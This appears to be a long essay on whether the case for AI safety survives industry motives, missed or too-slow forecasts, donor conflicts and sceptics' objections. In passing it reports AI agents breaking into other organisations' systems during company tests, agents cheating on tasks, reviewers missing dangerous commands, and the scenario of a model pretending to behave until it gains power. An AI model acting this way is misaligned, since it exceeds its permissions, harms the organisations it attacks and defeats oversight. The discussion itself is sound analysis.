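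If the industry has promoted a single story about extinction, it doesn't seem to have distracted the people who study AI risks either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 kinds of harm from AI, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

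### What a bad motive can discredit

If a company warns about AI only because warnings raise its share price, how much that motive matters depends on whether people have to take the company's word for its claims.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker says that it is. If the maker would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise the estimate to about 63%. But if the maker profits from sounding alarmed and would say so 80% of the time in either case, the listener should stay at 30%, because the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety.

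People can check an argument without trusting whoever made it. Nobody has to trust Omohundro to work out that a robot can't win at chess after someone switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem about the off-switch game would be just as valid if an AI company had paid for it, and Neth found its weak point by examining its assumptions. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Ball is right that the industry can influence which questions people ask, but that influence doesn't determine whether an argument is valid.

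Much of the evidence about current AI falls between these extremes, because companies run many of the tests. It helps to ask which result the company would have preferred. When Anthropic reported that human reviewers missed most dangerous commands, it was promoting an automatic alternative, so readers have a reason to be cautious. When it reported that its models had broken into other organisations' computers and that its own tests had given no warning, the admission was embarrassing. A cynic could still call that a boast about the models' abilities, so it is better to have someone outside the company check, as METR has agreed to do.

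Claims about the near future depend most on trust in insiders. Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might soon take over the internet rests partly on his judgement of systems he knows better than outsiders do. This problem will probably get worse. Of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. The public would then have to rely more on insiders for evidence of how urgent the danger is.

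Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would help with this, although Legum finds it unclear how the proposal would work in practice. Without such access, outsiders have good reason to discount a company's claim that its next model will be dangerous, and at least as much reason to discount a claim that it will be safe.

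## What happens to support for AI safety when forecasts miss or enthusiasm fades?

Most people can't check what insiders say about the next few years of AI, so they judge the insiders partly by whether their predictions come true on time. Support for AI safety therefore depends on forecasts far more than the case for it does. In the last five months of 2025, that support weakened quickly and on little evidence.

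### From GPT-5 to "Hype Correction"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcaster that the model made him feel "useless relative to the AI". According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, many people expected a big step towards AGI. They got a model with record benchmark scores and a string of bugs, and briefly lost access to the older models they were used to.

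Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* blamed much of the trouble on the model's name. OpenAI had led people to expect that each new number meant a bigger model trained with far more computing power, but GPT-5 was a refinement. It still fell exactly on the trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, and AI had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article predicted that most people would miss such details and that conversations about preparing for transformative AI would "seem less urgent".

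David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already declared on 9 August that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the statement in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks argued that these narratives assumed a rapid take-off, in which one leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different things. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he also argued that five American companies were competing hard, that open models offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost, and that AI still could not set its own objectives. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

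Close competition is evidence against the scenario in which one system pulls far ahead of all the others. That should matter to anyone who agrees with Hanson that early safety work makes sense mainly if such a scenario is likely. But it has little to do with whether people can oversee the systems that all five companies are building. An agent can also do harm without setting its own objectives, by pursuing a badly chosen one that somebody gave it.

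Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, calling the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". One disappointing product could count against AGI arriving within a few months, but it could hardly prove anything about the next ten years. In September, the prominent sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that if disappointment with GPT-5 had nudged them towards the pair's view, they had possibly misunderstood that view.

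By December, MIT Technology Review had published *Hype Correction*, a set of articles about the resetting of expectations for AI. One drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner. They still thought AGI was possible and extremely dangerous, and Russell insisted that the case for AI safety had never depended on AGI being imminent. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Toner thought that "a lot of people" should be working on the problem if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

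*The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that its interviewees were relieved to have extra time before AGI but frustrated with politicians. These reactions are consistent, although the paper describes them as a near contradiction. If AGI is delayed by two years but the necessary laws are delayed by four, people lose two years of preparation. The interviewees feared that recent policy progress, such as the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's new AI safety law, might be set back in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo said that AI policy "seems to be getting worse", and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

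### Crying wolf

Toner also warned of a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". If some advocates name a very early date and it passes uneventfully, the public may stop listening to all of them, including those who never gave a short timeline. Russell wrote in 2019 that he expected superintelligence in about eighty years. An uneventful 2027 would be consistent with that forecast, but a politician who remembers only that "the AI safety people" predicted disaster by 2027 is unlikely to make an exception for him.

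Even a forecaster with perfect judgement would face this problem. Kokotajlo thought AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was most likely to arrive in 2028, yet he gave a 73% chance that 2028 would pass without it. Toby Ord pointed out in his Forethought essay that academics may hope people hear a named year as a median, but most hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

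Marcus makes a related complaint that "doomsday noise" has drowned out many calmer predictions. He is "fully with the doomers" in wanting to prepare, but he thinks preparation must start from a realistic assessment of what AI can do now. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was roughly 8 to 15 years away, which before ChatGPT would have counted as a short timeline.

### How a scenario became a prophecy

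*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast with specific dates, is a story published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI learns to do all of a leading company's programming in 2027, speeds up AI research, and soon becomes superintelligent. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his co-authors tried to choose what they thought most likely for the big questions, such as the timeline and whether the AIs would be misaligned. They then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. Three independent details with a 20% chance each will all come true less than 1% of the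 time.

Ord says that many media outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction, when its authors had intended an important illustration. That is slightly generous to the authors, who put a year in the title and called 2027 their "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* noted in January 2026. But even the most likely year can have a low probability, and some of the authors had longer timelines.

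The Irish Examiner's article was a reprint from the Guardian, and its headline suggested that Kokotajlo now expected the apocalypse later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of "substantial errors" in this and similar articles. Reporters had compared the authors' old most likely year with a new median. They had also treated the default settings of the group's new forecasting model as Kokotajlo's opinion, when they were Lifland's.

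Comparing a forecaster's most likely year for AI's arrival with their median year can suggest a delay when the forecast hasn't changed. The median is later because the forecaster gives some probability to AI arriving decades from now and none to it arriving before today. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, so a reporter who took the first figure from one article and the second from the next would announce a two-year delay even if Kokotajlo hadn't changed his mind.

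His timeline had lengthened somewhat since he began work on the scenario, but it soon shortened again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

The confusion doesn't seem to have shut the AI Futures Project out of politics. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and its blog records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. But 2027, the year the scenario is named for, hasn't arrived yet. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole community when it does, because so many people have heard of the scenario.

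Another early date may cause trouble at about the same time. Anthropic has forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by someone who works on AI safety, expected events to have clearly falsified this forecast by mid-2027. The piece also found it unclear whether Anthropic meant that such AI was more likely than not. If the company meant a 30% chance, a miss would be little evidence about its judgement, but few people will remember a probability that it never stated plainly.

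### The forecasts that were too slow

The people who lost interest after GPT-5 misread the situation. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. His forecasts were among the more optimistic on the forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, but those about test scores were still much too low.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
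|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
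| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. It covered problems like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He reports that AI solved one in September 2026, on the equations that describe fluid flow. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

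Todd attributes his errors partly to the tendency to expect test scores to keep rising by the same number of points. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% and progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score of 10% will rise to 20% in the same time, not to 12%. He also wasn't sure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

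Company leaders mostly made the opposite mistake, though only slightly. According to Todd, anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. *AI 2027* did well by comparison. AI has advanced 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and the scenario's revenue figure for the largest AI company in September 2026, $38 billion a year, was well below Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion. Yet at 75% of the scenario's speed, something it placed two years away would take two years and eight months, so a forecast that accurate could still miss its named year and look like a failure.

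"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI checked a different set of forecasts, for the end of 2025, and found that most of the median forecasts were close to the actual results. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where it reached 72.6%, and their forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 percentage points too low. So forecasters seem to do reasonably well over a year or less and worse over the longer periods that matter for planning.

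Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This exception may matter more to public support than all the test scores, because few voters follow FrontierMath but most would notice if their neighbours lost their jobs. *AI 2027*'s own review of its predictions, in August 2026, found that its biggest error was about how much the public would care. The survey chosen to measure this showed no increase, though the review said the survey was probably a poor measure. So faster progress doesn't necessarily restore the support lost after a disappointing product.

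### Donors who own AI shares

Support for AI safety includes funding as well as public opinion. Much of the money that pays researchers and campaigners comes from people whose wealth rises and falls with AI companies. In 2024 Todd pointed out that the foundation Good Ventures, one of the field's largest funders, apparently still had investments in Meta, and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic has grown enormously since then and went public in November 2026, so some of those donors are presumably far richer now and would lose far more if its share price fell.

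Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, half of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. If AI shares fall by 60% and its other investments by 20%, it has $600 million left, and its annual grants drop from $50 million to $30 million. The example includes a fall in the other investments because AI shares are most likely to crash when the rest of the market is falling too. Todd thought donors' capital might halve.

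Effective altruism lost one of its biggest sources of money when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and AI safety faced a funding shortage in 2023. Todd expected an AI crash to cause a milder shortage, but he feared it would also turn opinion against the field, with critics calling safety advocates alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. He also feared that cancelled projects would hurt morale and lead to quarrels, which would attract more hostile press. The reaction to GPT-5, which came without a crash, suggests that he was right about the critics.

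Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy they call mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows, but so does the money they have to reduce it. If AI falls short of expectations, they have less money but also less need for it. Todd estimated that AI shares might outperform the overall market tenfold if transformative AI began to arrive, so a donor who had sold them would have much less to give when the money could do the most good.

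The hedge works only if share prices rise as the danger grows. In 2022, Nvidia's shares slumped while OpenAI was training GPT-4. A donor who had hedged with those shares would have been short of money shortly before ChatGPT brought the subject to public attention. A crash caused by debt or high interest rates could also cut the budget for safety research while the models continue to improve.

Critics of the strategy also see a conflict of interest. One of Todd's readers compared it to climate campaigners investing in oil companies, and argued that people with a fortune in AI shares will find reasons not to support a pause. Todd shared the worry but didn't think it outweighed a tenfold difference in funds. Donors could reduce both problems by keeping enough cash for a few years of grants, which would let researchers keep their jobs through a short slump. If AI took off, donors would miss gains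 only on the cash they had set aside.

### Should campaigners fear a crash or prepare to use it?

Todd responded to all this in 2024 by becoming more careful about hyping what AI would do in the short term, because such talk "makes it sound like the case for AI Safety depends on" near-term capabilities. He also wanted to be on record that a crash was possible. Giving such a warning takes little effort, and an advocate who has said in advance that AI shares might halve will look less foolish if they do.

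But caution can mislead people too. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. Looking back in October 2026, he thought he had underestimated the rate of progress. Toning the article down to protect his reputation would have made it even less accurate. Ord avoids some of this difficulty by giving a range of dates with probabilities, so that people hear about the early dates without mistaking them for promises. A range is harder to put in a headline, which is probably why advocates keep naming years.

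Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI, thinks a market crash would be an opportunity to win them. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), he argues that AI companies would struggle for a while to resist new rules because they would be short of money, their executives would be distracted, and journalists and the public would be angry about the waste. He has suggested limits on computing power, a ban on collecting training data without permission, protections for workers, and liability for harmful products.

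Ellen agrees with Todd that warnings about powerful AI would fail to persuade people after a crash, so he thinks campaigners should rely on complaints that don't require belief in AGI. Artists, environmentalists, privacy advocates and families targeted by deepfakes already have many such complaints. He doubts that the AI safety community could lead a coalition of these groups, because it has spent years advising companies and governments from the inside, has few people who can bring rival groups together, and has no experience of civil disobedience. He also thinks the inside strategy was already failing during the boom, when OpenAI closed its team for controlling superintelligence and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Enthusiasm for AI therefore doesn't guarantee support for making it safe.

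Several readers doubted that a crash would cause the outrage Ellen expected. One thought that bigger firms would buy the failing companies, people would go on using AI, and only investors, who are used to losses, would be angry. Another noted that Google has enough money to survive, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have rich backers. Ellen replied that the other groups were already angry and that a crash would make them more frustrated. He accepted that idle data centres would make computing power cheap for the remaining researchers, and worried that they might use it to invent better methods. Governments might also rescue the industry to keep up with China, which would let the companies keep their political influence.

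Ellen thought it better to prepare for a crash than to wait for a warning shot, an incident frightening enough to change people's minds. He argued that nobody can choose when such an incident happens, and that AI able to cause a convincing one might already be too powerful to restrict easily. Events in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against his view. Agents broke into other organisations' systems while the boom was still going, and within months the head of Anthropic was calling for a slowdown, even though nobody had died. It is unclear whether fear of those incidents will last long enough to produce binding rules.

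If Ellen is right, the way donors invest is a serious problem, because campaigners would have the least money when it could achieve the most. One of Todd's readers suggested that people who are very pessimistic about controlling AI could hold investments that gain when AI shares fall, then spend the profits during the extra time a crash might bring. They would lose a lot of money if the boom continued, so this makes sense mainly for donors who think they could do little good in that case anyway.

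## Can critics refute the case by showing that the forecasts are wrong?

Campaigners can lose their audience and donors when a forecast turns out wrong, but the error doesn't make any of the five premises false. Anyone who wants to refute the case for AI safety has to attack a premise, and the best-known sceptics do. They disagree about which premise is wrong, and all of them want at least some new rules for AI companies.

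### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly deny the control premise. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the most developed sceptical account. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely, but they think its effects on the economy will take decades.

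Their reason is that a new method has to pass through several slow stages before it changes much. Researchers invent the method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations gradually rearrange their work around them. A sudden research advance therefore needn't cause a sudden change in how organisations work. Electric power hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

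Safety concerns slow deployment further. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies couldn't train them in difficult traffic until they drove well in easier conditions. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it.

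Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that organisations will trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. Suppose somebody tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to look for deception.

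They favour methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety threshold, reversible actions, and "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what it needs for its task. They don't want a person to approve everything an AI system does, because that person would soon start approving actions without checking them. They think companies will mostly adopt such methods for commercial reasons. For example, Waymo was cautious with its self-driving cars and became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. Their analysis leaves out military AI, which is a large exception.

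Their main policy is resilience, society's capacity to limit damage whatever its source. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, recommends security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting control of powerful AI to a few organizations. They argue that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions provide little extra time and leave people badly exposed when they fail. But they admit that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together.

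### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users of AI determine how fast it spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful ones. Hospitals may deliberate for years about a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

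They also think slow adoption in most of the economy matters little, because they worry about adoption by governments, armed forces and AI companies. An AI company can use a new model for its own research almost immediately. If each new model helps make the next one much better, AI could become extremely capable before most factories have bought it.

The AI Futures Project agrees that ordinary controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they will be enough later. It compares the problem to espionage. Good passwords protect a business against most criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own employees are working for the enemy. Likewise, if an AI system is clever enough to defeat its controls, people need it not to want to.

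This disagreement depends partly on how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think luck limits how well anyone can do at many such tasks, and that people are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In 1980, someone might have put it at the level of professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified superforecasters who did better. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for naming tasks on which they could turn out to be wrong, and a clear lead for AI at either one would be strong evidence against their view.

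The economic evidence so far mostly supports the critics. In May 2026, even Derek Thompson, a journalist who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But AI itself has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues discussed Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $917. They criticised Google for saying that this took a single prompt, when the prompt was thousands of lines long, and for not releasing the code. But they accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

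The security incidents of 2026 are more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it. Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor had also acknowledged in their May essay that attackers don't have to wait for slow adoption. But Anthropic thinks that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented its incidents, and this is an ordinary precaution of the kind they recommend. The incidents therefore support their remedies but weaken their expectation that companies will apply them reliably.

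Even if "AI as Normal Technology" is right about the pace, it doesn't claim to know what comes after the decades it describes. It says that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Hanson makes the same point with his comparison to nuclear weapons in the year 1500. The AI Futures Project replies that a danger 50 or 100 years away would still be a problem for people's children, and that a few sensible precautions could be worthwhile now. The argument is now about how far ahead to prepare rather than about control, and better forecasts of the next five years would not resolve it.

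### Marcus on extinction

Gary Marcus accepts the possibility premise. In 2025 he expected AGI between 2033 and 2040. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026), Marcus responded to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus wrote that machines were not yet superintelligent, though he presumed they eventually would be. He didn't believe that they were trying to take over the world or would do so any time soon.

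His main objection is to the last step. Even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every human being. Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he found that part of the book weak. He also complains that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

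This is a reasonable demand. Yudkowsky often replies that you can be sure of losing to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves. But chess has fixed rules, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. No similar record exists for wars between people and machines, and killing the last survivors of a scattered species is harder than defeating its governments. Marcus gives a good reason to put a lower probability on extinction. His argument does much less to weaken the stakes premise, which requires only that the failure of oversight could be catastrophic, as a war that killed a tenth of humanity would be.

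In other respects Marcus supports the case. In October he said that AI would cost lives and that letting companies regulate themselves was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He also complains that none of the work funded by the people he calls "Doomers" has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem of AI safety. If he is right about that, the control premise is true.

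Nobody can check Marcus's confidence about 2030 until then. His doubts about language models look weaker than they did in 2025, since most forecasts of AI progress turned out too low. His dates for AGI could still be right, but if preparation takes ten years and begins at the end of 2026, it will finish near the end of 2036, about halfway through his range. Someone who rejects every forecast of disaster by 2030 and accepts Marcus's dates still has a strong reason to start preparing.

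### Newport's Tyrannosaurus

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, denies the premise that superintelligence is possible, or at least that anyone has established it. He thinks larger language models won't be nearly enough to produce it, and that AI companies avoid the problem by saying their models will work out the missing steps themselves.

Newport made the argument more vividly in an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference who talks for an hour about the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker thought anybody could soon clone one. Newport thinks that people who worried about AI spent years asking what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, and that after ChatGPT appeared they began asking what would happen when somebody did, without having learned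 how it could be done.

A reader who works on AI safety, but doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, replied with a modified example. In this version, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. Optimists expect to succeed in five years and sceptics in 15, and some founders of the field think the animals might wipe out humanity. The reader argued that people should then certainly be discussing fences. That seems right as an argument for preparing, but Newport is also right that spending and enthusiasm don't amount to a method. They support the incentive premise much more than the possibility premise, for which the human brain remains the best evidence.

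Newport's technical claims have a mixed record. When he wrote about the Tyrannosaurus, he said the best coding models struggled to produce anything consistently more advanced than basic demos. By April 2026, AI agents could usually complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In September, one of his readers pointed out that the leading models had scored no more than 2% early in the year on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, and had since solved it completely. Another reader replied that such tests measure well-defined knowledge rather than raw intelligence. Newport's claim that models can't yet design much better successors has held up better, at least in Epoch AI's test that October, when models failed to match a recent training method developed by people.

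Newport doesn't conclude that people can leave AI companies alone. He blames OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face on an obsession with superintelligence. In his account, the company took ordinary agents, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released large numbers of them to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on like this, and he suggested in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Congress might have to act. So although he rejects the strong conclusion, he accepts something close to the modest one.

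### Can anything count against the case?

Newport was wrong about coding, and Narayanan and Kapoor named predictions that could fail, so critics can fairly ask whether safety advocates also risk being proved wrong. If 2027 passes without AGI, advocates will say that the case never depended on the date, and they could say the same in 2040 and in 2090. Waiting can't refute a claim that something will happen at some unspecified time, so the independence from dates that Piper and Russell regard as a strength may look like a way to avoid ever being wrong.

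In 1863 the future novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would one day rule over people. He recommended destroying all of them. Butler wrote before neural networks or even electronic computers existed. If he could reach the same conclusion as people do today, perhaps modern evidence plays no real part in it, and the case is only unease about artificial minds with technical details added later.

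But an old idea can acquire new evidence. People imagined flying machines for centuries before engineers had good reason to think they could build one. The stronger the claim someone makes about the danger of AI, the more evidence it needs. Suppose a Victorian had given machines a 5% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe. To raise this to 10%, a person today needs evidence about twice as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To raise it to 95%, they need evidence 361 times as likely.

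Today's evidence could plausibly support the smaller increase. Agents cheat on tasks, human reviewers miss dangerous commands, and Anthropic's tests failed to reveal a serious problem before it released its models. All of this is more likely if AI is hard to control. But none of it would be very surprising if people eventually learn to control AI, so the evidence is far too weak to support a factor of 361. Anyone who is nearly certain of disaster must rely mostly on general arguments about what intelligent machines would do. Yudkowsky made these arguments long before today's models existed. More experiments with those models may do little to settle his disagreement with someone who finds such arguments weak.

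Advocates also have to let evidence weaken their case, not just strengthen it. If they treat a model that cheats as a sign of danger, they can't treat a model that behaves well as equally strong evidence that it is hiding its intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success with weak AI may tell people little about strong AI. If so, failures with weak AI should tell people less too. Researchers could address this difficulty by, for example, looking inside well-behaved models for signs of deception, and they would have to become less worried if reliable methods kept finding none.

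### Modest arguments for drastic policies

A different complaint is that advocates defend the modest conclusion but ask for policies that only the strong one would justify. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey, after a kind of medieval castle whose defenders lived in the pleasant but exposed bailey and retreated to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked.

Suppose a campaigner wants to ban the training of more capable models until 2040. A critic objects that nobody has shown that AI will take over the world. The campaigner replies that agents have already broken into other people's computers, so somebody obviously needs to supervise them. That is true, but it supports supervision rather than a ban lasting more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, avoids this mistake by arguing openly for the strong conclusion.

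The difference matters because a policy that helps if one conclusion is true can do harm if it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of making models freely available. This helps defenders and keeps a few companies from becoming too powerful if AI is a normal technology, but it could be disastrous if AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence. A compromise between openness and restriction would not address both worries.

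The critics therefore want stronger justification for what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if a government bypasses normal lawmaking. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project doubts that the critics apply this standard consistently, since they take seriously the danger that AI will erode social trust, and nobody has a precise model of that either. This is a good reply, because a government that acted only on uncontroversial predictions could do very little about new technology.

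Both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The modest conclusion is enough to justify all of these policies. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days needs a somewhat stronger justification, but it would do fairly little harm if AI turned out to be normal. A pause of many years needs the strong conclusion, and campaigners for such a pause should defend that conclusion directly.

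### Pascal's mugging

Yoshua Bengio has said that even a 1% or 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe would be unacceptable. Critics worry that an argument like this can justify anything, because the same reasoning could be applied to a chance of one in a trillion.

Yudkowsky himself described the problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on the existence of God because the possible reward is infinite. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't be certain it's false. If you judge the threat by multiplying the number of deaths by their probability, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong.

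Newport thinks the modern worry about AI grew out of similar reasoning. In his history of the movement, its members used expected value, which is how good or bad an outcome is multiplied by its probability. They argued that preventing a sufficiently terrible event could be worth a lot of money even if the event was extremely unlikely.

Bengio's figures don't lead to Pascal's mugging by themselves. There are about eight billion people, so a 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to 0.008 of a death, which would justify very little. The problem arises when somebody also counts enormous numbers of possible future people. If there could be 10²⁰ of them, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that they never live amounts to 100 million expected lost lives. Bengio's argument works without counting future people, because the deaths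 of people alive today are bad enough.

A 0.1% chance also isn't especially small by the standards of ordinary safety. Homeowners insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Many people who worry about AI give much higher figures. The safety researcher who answered Newport thought any estimate between 20% and 80% for superintelligence within 20 years was reasonable, and that it was a serious mistake to treat this as a version of Pascal's wager.

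Narayanan and Kapoor object to the figures themselves. Car insurers have records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has anything similar for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates of extinction risk as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. They give the example of an asteroid called YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before later measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, they think the uncertainty about nuclear war reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observations are unlikely to remove it.

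The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war have the same weakness. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project also points to early 2020, when some commentators thought a pandemic was too speculative to worry about because nobody had proved that the new coronavirus would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan. Governments that waited for proof lost valuable time. The example benefits from hindsight, and the project admits that other scares came to nothing, but it is right that people who don't know whether a risk is real shouldn't plan as though they know it isn't.

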